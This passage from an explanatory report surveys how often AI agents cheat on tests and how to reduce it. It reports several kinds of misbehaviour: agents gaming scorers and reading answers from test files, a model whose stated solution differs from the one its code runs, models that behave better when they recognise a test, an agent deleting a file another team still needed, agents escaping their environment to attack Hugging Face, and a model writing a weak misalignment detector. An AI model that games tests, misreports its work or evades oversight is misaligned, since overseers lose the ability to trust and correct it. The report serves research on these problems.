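The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance, but the order near the top is uncertain. With about 125 runs per model, a rate of 0.8% is about one run, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

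The test also counts behavior other than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A policy could take this harmful shortcut out of carelessness, without exploiting any flaw in a reward.

Other tests give very different rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that all but one cheated. Under the standard prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Excluding those passes lowers the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating on cybersecurity tasks in all five leading models it tested. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports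 that most of them would not admit it when asked. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which offers agents shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, rates for 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

Such differences make a single cheating rate hard to interpret. Cybersecurity tasks reward a model for getting around obstacles, so models may cheat more on them than on office work. Comparing models on the same test is more informative. On Gray Swan's test, the cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5.

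### Better aims or better knowledge of the grader

A lower measured cheating rate could mean that a model has become less prone to cheat, or that it has become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model cheats on 5% of the tasks it recognises as tests and 30% of the tasks it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of an evaluator's tests, its measured rate is 25%. If a later version recognises 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 10%, even though the model still cheats on 30% of the tasks it doesn't recognise as tests.

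At least one recent model seems to cheat less when it recognises that it is being tested. In November 2026, peralice, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a task with a deliberately tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

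Even without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor, which could be due to better aims or a greater ability to spot the test unaided. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two models tied on Gray Swan's test. Some of Fable 5.2's solutions looked honest but were cheating. The model said they used certain numbers, but the code used slightly different ones that changed what the solution did. It also exploited weaknesses in a task from an ordinary coding benchmark. The post describes its findings as very tentative, and the before-and-after comparison covers only one environment and one added line.

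Anthropic's own tests also found more awareness of testing in Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2's sibling model. Reviewers with access to the model's internal activity judged that it had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the consequences as unreal and behave worse.

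Reading the model's reasoning doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI found that between the late o3 checkpoint and the released model, falsification in the regulatory-reports test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and written reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The released model may be honest for better reasons, or it may have the same reasons as before and no longer write them down. OpenAI said it was still working on a way to tell which. In another test, where an honest agent has to admit that a coding task is impossible, written reasoning about graders and oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

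The effect of explicit rules against cheating is similarly ambiguous. In Kouremetis's experiment, stricter instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Much of that drop could be ordinary obedience, since the stricter instructions told models that internet searches were forbidden, which they may not have known. But four models cheated more when told not to, and eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt. The cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

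Incidents outside ordinary testing are another reason for caution. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal recounts that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

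The falling rates are therefore good evidence that new models cheat less in tests they can recognise, but weaker evidence about what they do elsewhere. The grader gap is one way to tell the two explanations apart. If a released model cheats less because its aims have improved, it should behave about the same under opposed beliefs about the grader. A large gap would suggest that it has only learned what graders reward.

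### Permission to cheat during training

Inoculation prompting, the temporary permission to cheat tried in *Steering RL Training*, changes the prompt but not the reward. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training rather than only permitting it. For example, if some of the training programs cheat on their tests, the training prompt includes an instruction to hard-code a solution that passes. The method reduced how much of the unwanted behaviour the model learned in four settings.

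Inoculation prompting is nearly the reverse of the perfect-labels experiment:

| Answers used for training | Instruction to cheat in the training prompt | Effect once the instruction is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, but written under an instruction to cheat | Removed | GPT-4o-mini cheats more |
| Honest, but written under an instruction to cheat | Kept | GPT-4o-mini cheats less |
| Cheating | Added | The model learns less cheating than without it |

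The size of the training loss may explain both. Suppose a model writes a certain cheating program 2% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it. The loss is −log 0.02, or 3.9, without the instruction and −log 0.9, or 0.1, with it. Because the loss is already low with the instruction, training does little to change the model's default behaviour. In the perfect-labels experiment, deleting the instruction made reasoning about how to pass the tests less likely given the prompt, so the model had to change more to reproduce it.

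The largest reported benefit concerns what a model learns besides cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic researchers taught a model ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that the company had used for real models. The model learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, when the model had to write a tool for detecting misalignment, it wrote a weak one, probably to avoid detection. Safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming tasks.

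Changing one line of the training prompt to present reward hacking as acceptable cut this wider misalignment by 75% to 90%. The same cheating answers earned the same rewards, so the difference must have come from what cheating meant in context. A model that cheats against instructions may learn that it is the kind of model that breaks rules, while a model with permission to cheat learns only how to do its task. More varied safety training removed the misalignment completely, but the researchers had designed that training with this kind of misalignment in mind, so the tests were not independent of the training.

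Inoculation does not reliably stop the cheating itself, as its uneven results in *Steering RL Training* showed. Developers also have to know which behaviour to name in the prompt.

In October 2026, Hu, Ward and colleagues described GRAFT, a related method that acts on the weights instead of the prompt (*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog). Penalising detected cheating can teach a policy to cheat in ways the monitor misses. GRAFT instead lets the policy learn from the detected cases, but confines those updates to a separate set of parameters. The developer deletes these parameters after training, which removes the cheating they have absorbed. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this also prevented kinds of cheating that the monitors could not detect, while the policy still learned the intended task.
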